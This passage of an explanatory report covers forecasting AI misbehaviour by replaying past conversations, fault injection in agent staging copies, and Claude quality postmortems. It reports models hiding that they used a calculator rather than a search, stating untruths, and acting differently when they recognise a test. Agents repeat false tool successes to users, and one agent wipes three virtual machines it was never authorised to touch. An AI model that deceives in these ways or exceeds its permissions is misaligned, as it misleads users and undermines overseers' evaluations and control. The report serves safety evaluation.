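| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
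| Presenting as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted that this would almost disappear, which could have led an organisation to stop monitoring for it. Instead, it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the predicted rate.

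To score a forecast, the researchers used

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] ÷ N,

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of live replies in the sample and K is the number that the grader marked. A lower score is better. An error in a common category costs more than the same proportional error in a rare one, so a few categories decide the result. The replay's success with tool results almost exactly offset its failure with made-up facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of what was left.

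The replay's forecast was more accurate than assuming the old rates would continue in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI reasonably treats the large changes as the most important for a release decision. But selecting the categories that changed most favours the replay, because the old rates are then certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each one, and nobody knows before the release which categories those will be.

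The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were also made in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the copy more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day. The researchers later corrected two mistakes that had made the replay look better than it was, and they no longer count it as confirmed that the replay forecast rates better than the hard prompts did.

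Replay can also be used to find faults that nobody has thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that their audit would have caught it before that release, although a later replay was badly wrong about how common it was. The evidence comes from a single, fairly frequent fault, and the researchers ran the audit after OpenAI already knew about it.

### Running the unchanged model in the copy

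The forecast for calculator hacking could have failed because people asked GPT-5.4 different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because GPT-5.4 behaved differently in the copy than in ChatGPT. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the live rate, apart from chance, would come from the copy.

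The whole error is the product of two parts:

forecast ÷ live rate = (rate on old conversations in the copy ÷ rate on new conversations in the copy) × (rate on new conversations in the copy ÷ live rate).

The first part is the effect of the change in conversations, and the second is the effect of the copy's inaccuracies. These errors can have opposite signs, so a forecast may be accurate only because they cancel.

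Most of the largest errors came from the copy. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than about 2.5 times. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by 21 times, so the copy must account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect the main cause was that the copy ran the model through different software from the live service, an ordinary engineering problem they have since fixed.

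Any AI failure exercise could use the same check. Before degrading anything, the retailer runs its healthy agent in the copy on last week's conversations and counts the wrong refund quotes. If the agent misquotes 1% of refunds in the live service and 3% in the copy, something in the copy is producing errors, perhaps an out-of-date policy document or an order system that returns blanks. The check takes little work and puts no customer at risk, because it involves no fault. The retailer must also know its live error rate, which it can measure by grading a sample of live replies in the same way.

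If the retailer cannot make the copy match the live service, it can still compare the two agents inside the copy. Suppose the healthy agent misquotes 1% of refunds in the live service and 3% in the copy, while the stand-in misquotes 12% in the copy. The stand-in's error rate is four times the healthy agent's in the same copy, which suggests a rate of about 4% in the live service. This assumes that the copy inflates both agents' errors by the same factor. Comparing the stand-in's 12% directly with the live rate of 1% would make it look twelve times as bad.

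In OpenAI's figures, comparing GPT-5.4's replay rates with GPT-5.2's live rates would have suggested that eight categories changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but the live rates moved in the predicted direction in only five of them. Harassment, for example, would have seemed to fall from 56.0 to 36.5 in 100,000, but the live rate rose to 63.4. GPT-5.2's replay rate was 37.6, so almost all of the apparent fall came from comparing a live rate with a replay rate. The direction forecasts that did so well used replay rates for both models.

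OpenAI repeated the check in its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model. It replayed GPT-5.5's live conversations using the same model, and the median error was again a factor of 1.5. Chance could explain some of the differences, but not several others. So the copy still didn't match live use after the repairs, and the median doesn't show which categories are the problem.

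Repairing a copy can make test results harder to compare. OpenAI used replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to make forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the copy so much that it could no longer check those forecasts fairly against the live rates. A retailer that keeps improving its staging copy between exercises will also struggle to tell whether the agent or the copy got better. Rerunning the healthy agent after each change would help.

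A copy of the order system that passes the check may still fail once something is broken. It may correctly answer all the ordinary requests that a healthy agent makes. But a degraded stand-in might request a refund on an order that does not exist, or request the same refund six times, and the check doesn't test how the copy would respond.

### Imitating a coding agent's tools

The copy is hardest to build when the model uses tools. A coding agent may call them hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests. The files have usually changed since the original conversation, and giving an untested model access to the live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. During OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and wiped those,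 possibly along with unsaved work.

OpenAI had a second language model play the part of the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the last stage of tasks originally done with GPT-5.4, and the tool simulator (also GPT-5.4) made up what each tool would have returned. The researchers gave the simulator four kinds of help:

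- **The original conversation.** If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and if the call is similar, it can adapt the result.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator can run commands on this in an isolated container and report what really happens.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** This shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
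- **Read-only access to outside services.** The simulator can look things up but cannot change them.

To measure realism, the researchers gave another model the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds of help. Guessing would give 50%. Each kind of help raised the figure by itself, and combining them raised it further.

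The original conversation is especially useful for a failure exercise because it records tool failures that actually happened, such as a service that was briefly unreachable. According to the researchers, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulated tool that always works would make an agent look safer than it is. The recorded failures are less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one, as a badly degraded stand-in probably would.

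A realistic answer may also be wrong. If the retailer's stand-in asks for a cash refund at six weeks, a simulator could return a correctly formatted confirmation when the real payments system would have refused. A judge looking for signs of fakery would have no reason to flag it. For rules like this refund limit, it is probably better to run the real code in isolation, as OpenAI did for commands that needed no outside service.

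Later tests with newer models were slightly less favourable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, judged the simulated endings to be real 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 and, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. These rates may be lower only because Sol is better at spotting fakes.

There is some evidence that replays of coding tasks predict live behaviour. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with the same model, rates of misbehaviour were close to the live ones. Before GPT-5.6 came into wide use inside the company, OpenAI used a replay to predict that the model would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

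Serious misbehaviour is rare even in large replays. When GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redid the same 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged it in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. That difference is enough to show that Astra did better, but 34 cases spread over several types of misbehaviour are too few to draw firm conclusions about any one type.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

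A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some safety tests. It can also distort a failure exercise. Suppose the retailer feeds its agent false order records to see whether it will refuse a doubtful refund. If the agent suspects a test, it may check the records twice, and the retailer would conclude that its customers are safer than they are. If the stand-in is only a script that alters finished replies, it cannot suspect a test, although a second model that checks those replies might.

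To measure how recognisable each setting was, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. The June version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes the full figures:

| Source of the conversation | Share that GPT-5.2 classed as a test |
|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% |
| Replay of past conversations | 5.12% |
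| Six groups of standard tests | 98.89% to 100% |

The standard tests ranged from mathematics competitions to situations designed to elicit cheating. GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised them mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The live conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

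The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about its behaviour being tested. These appeared in 0.018% of live conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of the tests designed to reveal scheming. Compared with a classification, a written remark is better evidence that the model noticed a test while it was working, but a model can also notice without writing it down.

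Both sets of figures come from chat, and the later results for coding agents are less reassuring. In the replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that the original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than the replay. Astra and Sol did the same tasks in the same copy, yet Astra's reasoning showed this awareness more than three times as often. A copy that is realistic enough for one model may therefore not be for the next, so an organisation should repeat this measurement whenever it changes models.

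OpenAI also compared the two models on only the tasks where neither had written down any suspicions. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Its better behaviour therefore doesn't seem to depend on the suspicions it wrote down.

### Borrowing other people's conversations

New companies and outside auditors have no past conversations to replay, but they could use a public collection. The researchers tried WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting others publish what they wrote. Newer models wrote new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations.

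The WildChat replay's estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that the old conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in live use. The conversations long predate that model, so a replay can evidently reveal a new fault without containing any earlier example of it.

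WildChat was much worse for forecasting misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Borrowed conversations would probably help test how a refund agent explains the policy but do little to test how it uses the refund tool.

Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss of accuracy for cases where the model hides its uncertainty. This makes sense because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

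### Replacing the new model with a degraded one

OpenAI used replay to forecast the behaviour of models it intended to release. It did not inject faults or test deliberately worse models. It is a fairly safe inference from the method that a retailer could run the same procedure with a degraded stand-in in place of the new model, since the steps are the same for any model that can write the next reply.

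The retailer would learn how often the stand-in misquotes refunds, on which kinds of question, and whether the retailer's automatic checks catch the errors. It could also replay the same conversations with faults of different severity, for example by removing the refund policy from the instructions and then by substituting last year's policy, to find out which faults the checks miss.

How well the counts would carry over to the live service is less certain. When OpenAI replayed one model's conversations with the next model, the change in conversations caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. But successive GPT-5 models are much more alike than a healthy agent and a broken one. In a live failure, the agent's first wrong quote also stays in the conversation and may lead it to repeat or defend the mistake. A replay misses this effect because the stand-in always follows the healthy agent's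 replies.

In early experiments, OpenAI found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. This suggests that one turn is enough to estimate the share of bad replies, but it doesn't show what users do after a bad reply, which the forecasts never included. For mental health and self-harm, OpenAI also runs tests with artificial users who react to the model, because some problems emerge only over a long exchange.

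Rare faults need a very large replay. If a fault affects a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in N replies is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which reaches 95% when N is about 3 ÷ p. A retailer with 20,000 stored conversations can therefore expect to see faults that occur at least once in about 6,700 replies. A fault that occurs once in ten million has only a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

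A tester can measure rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations where they are likely and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose that 1% of the retailer's conversations concern gift vouchers. It replays 2,000 of those and 2,000 others, and the stand-in gets 10% of the first group wrong and 0.5% of the second. The overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 0.6%. A random sample of 4,000 conversations would have included only about 40 on vouchers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a related idea to the replies to a single question, since a model that answers safely a thousand times may still answer harmfully the next time. Both approaches require knowing roughly which conversations or replies are likely to go wrong.

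A replay is also limited to what people were asking when the conversations took place. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the service, but the researchers still concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations. For the retailer, conversations from October would be of little use for predicting failures in the first week of January, when many customers are returning presents. And if the shop has just given its agent the power to exchange goods as well as refund them, no stored conversation shows how customers will ask for exchanges once they know the agent can arrange them.

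## Faults injected into language-model agents in staging copies

Some researchers deliberately try to make AI agents fail in staging copies, where failures harm nobody outside the test. Such a copy usually consists of a small database, tools that read and change it, and an agent with a task. A program called an injector sits between the agent and the tools and replaces some of the tools' responses with faulty ones. The researchers reset the database after each run so they can test the next agent with the same fault at the same point.

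### ReliabilityBench

For *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) built small copies of a calendar, a travel agency, a support desk and an online shop, with five tasks for each. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. The database lists one flight at 300 and another at 500, and at the end a short program checks whether Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheaper one. The agent's own account of the booking doesn't affect the result, so if a fault removes the cheaper flight from the search results, the agent may report that it has booked the cheapest flight and still fail the run.

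In the main experiment, the injector gave each tool call a 17.5% chance of failing. Half the faults were timeouts or errors for sending too many requests, and the rest were incomplete, outdated or rearranged data. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now well out of date, in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and calling tools, while Reflexion adds a step where the model reviews its own failures. Some runs also reworded the request, for example with synonyms or irrelevant details. Each model completed 480 runs, and another 320 runs tested different faults separately.

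Rewording lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Faults lowered it by 7.5 percentage points with ReAct and 10 with Reflexion. In the 320 separate runs, however, agents succeeded 96.25% of the time with mixed faults. Gupta concludes that limits on the number of requests do the most damage, but the difference is too small to rank the faults. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs (93.75%) with only request limits and in 79 of 80 (98.75%) with only timeouts.

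Gemini's 480 runs cost 12 cents in total and GPT-4o's cost $9.77, so a retailer could rerun hundreds of faults every time it changed its agent. In AWS's guidance on running agents, the page *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least once a month, "while the environment is safe to break".

### Comparing systems under the same fault

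A staging copy can repeat a fault exactly, so researchers can change one part of the system and see whether the outcome changes. *When Messages Go Wrong* tested teams of message-passing agents this way in more than 29,000 runs. With the same faults, teams with a flat layout completed 53.0% of their tasks, while teams in a chain or hierarchy completed about 3%, mainly because the final agent in a flat layout could often get the missing evidence by another route. Among matched runs that had failed, switching to the flat layout made 19.3% to 27.0% succeed, while switching the language model made at most 4.5% succeed. This comparison would be hard to make on a live service, because two real incidents rarely hit the same request at the same step.

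Even after the database is reset, a language model can take a different path through the same task each time. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, ran tasks with and without a single one-second delay. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents design, write and test software together, delaying one model call made runs 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was about 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs pulled up the average. Some of those runs may have been slow by chance, and a run that happened to take a minute longer would look as if the delay had been amplified 60-fold. Comparing two sets of runs without the delay would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

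### A tool that falsely reports success

The most instructive fault in these studies produces no error message. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, injected it into a copy of an airline's booking system, where another language model plays the customer. A typical run goes as follows:

1. The customer asks to change the flights in a reservation. The agent looks up the reservation and sends the change to the booking tool.
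2. The injector blocks the change but returns the tool's usual response, "status: success".
3. The agent tells the customer that the new flight is booked.
4. The agent may look up the reservation again, before or after telling the customer. The look-up tool works normally and returns the old flight.
5. When the run ends, the database still contains the old flight, and the customer has a promise of a new one.

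He and colleagues gave an agent this fault only on tasks that it had already solved without one, and started every run from the same reset state. A failure was therefore unlikely to come from the task simply being too hard. They tested five current or recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4. Their published figures give this breakdown of 141 runs:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it treated the change as successful |
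|---|---|---|
| Before it first relied on the result | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Every agent that didn't check the database first repeated the false result, as did 30% of those that had seen the old flight there. The models differed greatly in whether they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna checked first in all 29 of its runs and repeated the false result only once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked and repeated it in all 30.

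A small prompt in the copy's interface also changed the result. In a matched set of 115 runs, agents accepted the false success 76 times when the interface prompted them to read the reservation back, and all 115 times when He and colleagues removed that prompt. If a retailer's staging tools word their responses differently from the live ones, the test could give a badly wrong estimate of how often the agent checks its work.

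Of the 27 agents that saw the old reservation only after claiming success, 26 were no longer claiming it by the end of the run. The simulated customer was still in the chat to hear the correction, but a real customer might have left before then and gone to the airport on the wrong day.

Other studies also find that agents cope better with errors they can see. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed about nine in ten tests when the tool itself failed, but only about five in ten when the tool worked and returned bad data. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, 20.7% of all failures with complete records gave no immediate warning, compared with 76.2% of those where part of a message was missing.

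Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, replaced correct tool outputs with wrong but plausible ones in 100 artificial tasks. Systems without a verifier, a component that checks answers against the evidence, returned undetected wrong answers in 13.2% to 17.6% of cases. The four fault rates tested ranged from zero to 30% and averaged 15%, so these systems seem to have missed nearly every injected error. Systems with a verifier returned no undetected wrong answers. A live verifier would probably miss some errors, because these tools were simple and the right answers were known in advance. In a smaller test with a live language model, adding the verifier raised successful runs only from 29 to 30 out of 30.

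### A refund that may have gone through

When ReliabilityBench injects a timeout, it returns an error without running the tool, so the agent can safely try again. In a live shop, the payment system may send a refund just before the connection breaks. The agent sees the same timeout, but if it tries again, the customer may receive the money twice.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this problem on a small database of alerts, support tickets and cases. The database keeps its own record of every action it carries out, separate from the agent's log, so Xu could compare what happened with what the agent's software recorded. In some trials, Xu crashed the software after the database had acted but before the software had logged the result. In others, the same request arrived twice.

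In 200 such pairs of trials, basic software repeated the action 117 times, while software with a full set of safeguards never did. Each action had a fixed identifier, and the database did not carry out an action with the same identifier twice. Engineers call a request idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

Repeating a request did damage for some actions but not others. In a later set of 100 trials, Xu delayed or suppressed the database's response. The basic software duplicated all 66 alerts and ticket updates, but none of the 34 changes to the status of a case. The database changed a case only if the case had the expected earlier status, so it rejected the second request. A refund tool without a similar check, such as paying only orders marked "unpaid", could send the money twice.

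Preventing duplicate actions doesn't show whether an action happened. Xu switched off the software's post-crash database check. No action ran twice, but in all 100 known cases the software could not determine whether the action had run at all. A retailer in this position could avoid issuing a second refund but be unable to tell the customer whether the first went through.

The full safeguards also cut operations per second to about a seventh of the basic software's, on computers serving no real customers. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, but they all reused 96 stored model responses to 24 invented cases. The trials are good evidence about this software but weaker evidence about the variety of requests a live agent would send.

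### What a reset puts back

A resettable database makes damage easy to measure. Suppose the retailer's copy starts with 40 orders and no refunds, and after the run it contains one cash refund of $120 on a six-week-old order. Only the agent could have changed the database, so the wrong refund is the entire difference between the final state and the correct one. In the live shop, thousands of other orders would change during the run, and staff might correct some mistakes before anyone counted them.

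The reset then deletes the refund. In the live shop, the customer would already have the $120 and the confirmation email, and might have spent the money.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, whoever made the change must be able to reverse it without another person's help, and nobody outside can have seen the change or acted on it. A staging copy meets all three by design. A live refund fails the second condition if the retailer needs the customer or a bank to return the money, and an email fails the third as soon as the customer reads it.

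Many actions fall in between. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action compensable if it can't be fully reversed but a further action can make the result acceptable. Its examples are sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. For the retailer, a voucher might settle a complaint about a wrong quote. A database check would show that the voucher was issued, but not whether the customer accepted it as fair.

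Many of the tools that agents use can take irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and put 115 in their most severe class, which is 21% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 outside the safest class. These labels are drafts. One of the authors later reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and kept 75 but raised the severity of 67, so the count of 115 may be too low.

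Little research on agents covers how to reverse their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll back changes.

Even a change inside the company's own database can be hard to reverse once other people have worked on it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased a colleague's later edits. Deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. The database then matched its starting state, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row. Rollback therefore looks safer in a staging copy used by a single agent than it would be where colleagues are editing the same data.

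The retailer can recover some of this information by keeping a separate log of simulated emails and payments that the reset doesn't clear. If a faulty agent sends 30 wrong confirmations, the log will still contain them after the reset restores the orders. It won't show how many customers would have read the emails, made plans or called to complain.

### How production-like the faults are

Gupta describes the conditions in *ReliabilityBench* as "production-like", but set the fault rates by hand and tested no live service. Gupta is therefore guessing when advising readers to expect a success rate of 70–80% in live use from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark.

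The share of tasks that faults spoil depends heavily on the fault rate. An agent that makes five tool calls in the copy, each with a 17.5% chance of failing, has a 62% chance of meeting at least one fault. If the retailer's live tools fail once in 200 calls (an invented figure), the chance is 2.5%. If the agent mishandles one in ten tasks that contain a fault, faults would spoil about 6% of tasks in the copy and 0.25% in the live shop. It is safer to use the copy to estimate how often the agent mishandles a fault, and to take the fault rate from live logs.

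In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on real reports from projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects and used a language model to classify the failures described. About 91% of the failures they used were permanent, meaning they lasted until somebody fixed them.

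They then ran 25 tasks on two open models in three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs with and without faults. Another language model scored the results. With faults, agents still finished 93% of the runs, but the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The scores may be too high, because in 27 of the 450 faulty runs the scoring model gave credit for a plausible answer that the agent had produced with little or no proper use of the tools. A database check like Gupta's avoids this problem, but it only works for tasks that should leave a particular record.

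The drop is far larger than Gupta's. The tasks, models and scoring all differ, but the duration of the faults is probably an important reason. An agent can get past a brief fault by retrying, but a permanent one forces it to find another way or admit that it cannot finish.

Public bug reports underrepresent brief faults, because people seldom report a glitch that disappears when they retry. The reports also show how common each fault is relative to the others, but not how often tools fail, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress profile. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred in their runs were brief or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about those.

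Independent faults can also make retries look too effective. *ReliabilityBench* draws a new random number for each call, so with a 17.5% fault rate, three attempts in a row all fail about once in 187 times. If the same share of failures came from outages that outlasted the agent's retries, all three attempts would fail 17.5% of the time, or 33 times as often. Permanent faults avoid this problem within a run. But Iannillo and colleagues drew faults separately for each run, so their experiment doesn't reproduce an outage in which every agent in a shop loses the same payment tool at once.

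These copies also have little or no real load. *ReliabilityBench* generates rate-limit errors at random, regardless of how many requests agents send. An agent that retries aggressively cannot slow down other agents or start a retry storm. No people respond to the faults either. Gupta's agents receive a written task and work alone, and the customer in *SSCBench* is a language model. No support worker gets an angry call or has to decide whether to switch off the agent, so the studies cannot show how long a fault would last before staff stopped it.

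As of December 2026, no published study appears to have injected the same faults into an AI agent in a staging copy and then in a live service. Suresh Babu and Agrawal leave tests on live systems to future work, and Iannillo and colleagues recommend their injector only for staging. Nobody knows how closely success rates in these copies match those in live use, or whether the copies rank agents in the same order as live use would.

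A retailer could make part of the comparison without breaking anything live. When a real tool fails, the retailer can save the faulty responses and inject them into its staging copy. If the staging agent apologises and hands the customer to a colleague, but the live agent had spent an hour promising refunds, the retailer would know that the copy is missing something and could use the live transcripts to help find out what.

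## Claude's quality drops of 2025 and 2026, which internal tests missed

Twice in eight months, Anthropic released changes that made its Claude models worse but did not take them offline. Each fault passed the company's own checks and reached users, and Anthropic published a detailed postmortem (an analysis of what went wrong) both times. The incidents can serve as natural experiments, which are unplanned events that researchers study as if someone had arranged them.

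Companies usually write postmortems only about faults that escaped their tests. The two incidents can therefore show what kinds of fault internal tests miss, but not how often the tests miss them.

### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and also sells it through Amazon and Google. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

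On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers throughout a conversation while others noticed nothing.

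The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so the reply to a question in English might contain a few Thai characters.

The third fault, from the same week, was harder to find. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and then picks one of the likelier ones at random. Anthropic found the likelier words with a fast, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely ones. A bug in the software that prepares programs for the TPUs sometimes made this method drop the most likely word. Engineers had noticed missing words in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding this deeper bug.

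The bug appeared only with certain model settings and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). It could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic suspected it had affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there.

### Why tests and trial releases missed them

Anthropic relied on standard test sets, safety tests, performance measurements and spot checks by its engineers, and it released changes to small groups first. The tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent may write a faulty line and correct it when the program fails to run, and a test that scores only the finished program then records a success.

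As in the Netflix example of one failing brand of television, an average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose that Claude passes 80% of test questions on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones (invented figures). Misrouting 0.8% of requests then lowers the average by only 0.16 percentage points. For a drop to be twice its standard error, which is a common minimum for taking it seriously, engineers have to ask each version about

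4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. That comes to about 500,000 questions at first and 1,300 in the worst hour. If the engineers compared the two kinds of server directly, 40 questions would be enough.

A test also has to pass through the faulty component to detect the fault. Engineers who send their questions straight to a correctly configured server will never see a routing fault. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems to catch this sort of error, which suggests that its earlier tests had this gap.

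The postmortem does not explain why the small trial releases showed nothing. A trial of the routing change in early August could not have revealed the 16% misrouted share, because that required a second change 24 days later. The result would also have depended on which customers were in the trial. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below one request in 250,000 on Google's, so a trial with Google's customers would almost certainly have found nothing.

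InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the programmer Mike Hearn criticized an apparent lack of unit tests and Anthropic's plan to rely even more on evaluations of the whole model. The criticism seems fair for the third fault. The faulty code returned correct results on an ordinary processor, so engineers could have compared its output on the two kinds of chip without judging Claude's prose. They would still have needed to try the right batch sizes, which depend on live load. Shadow traffic could have supplied these if the copy receiving it ran on the same chips as the live service.

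### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second incident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect developers who used the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it acts. At the higher setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's internal tests had shown that the lower setting was much faster and slightly less capable, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss. It later made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at the new default even as complaints came in, so usage data alone could have suggested that they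 were satisfied. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, contained the caching fault described below. The third, on 16 April, was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final reply.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concludes that internal tests and staff use caught none of the three problems because internal builds differed from public ones, one problem had an unusual trigger, and the set of tests was narrow. That explanation fits the second and third problems better than the first, where Anthropic knew about the loss of quality and accepted it.

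### How a session lost its earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, including the model's own earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made each edit. A cache keeps a processed form of this text for a while, which makes the next turn faster and cheaper. Suppose a developer is using Claude Code to repair a shop's refund program:

1. Over the morning, the model reads the program, works out that two files disagree about the refund limit, and edits the first.
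2. The developer goes to lunch for more than an hour, and the cache drops the conversation. The next request will have to process everything again.
3. When the developer returns, Claude Code removes all but the latest block of reasoning to make that request smaller. Anthropic intended this to happen once.
4. Because of the bug, Claude Code does the same at every later turn. If the developer sends a message while the model is in the middle of using a tool, that counts as a new turn, and the reasoning behind the current piece of work disappears as well.
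5. The model can still see that it edited the first file but no longer knows why. It may read the same files again, repeat itself or choose an odd tool.

The removals also caused later requests to miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. To find the fault, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for an hour, or move the clock forward, and then continue past the first turn, on which the program behaved as intended. A replay that feeds stored messages to the agent without the original pauses would not trigger the fault.

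Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One changed how messages queue on the server and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested versions built for the public.

Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code. This would remove differences such as the queueing experiment, but it might not have exposed the caching bug. A tester using the public build would still have needed to resume a session after a long break, and the display change would have had to leave the bug visible in that session. Running the same model in both settings, as OpenAI did with its replay, could reveal that two builds differ, but only if the test sessions include long breaks.

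Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards it gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes contained it.

### The drop of 3% that a broader test found

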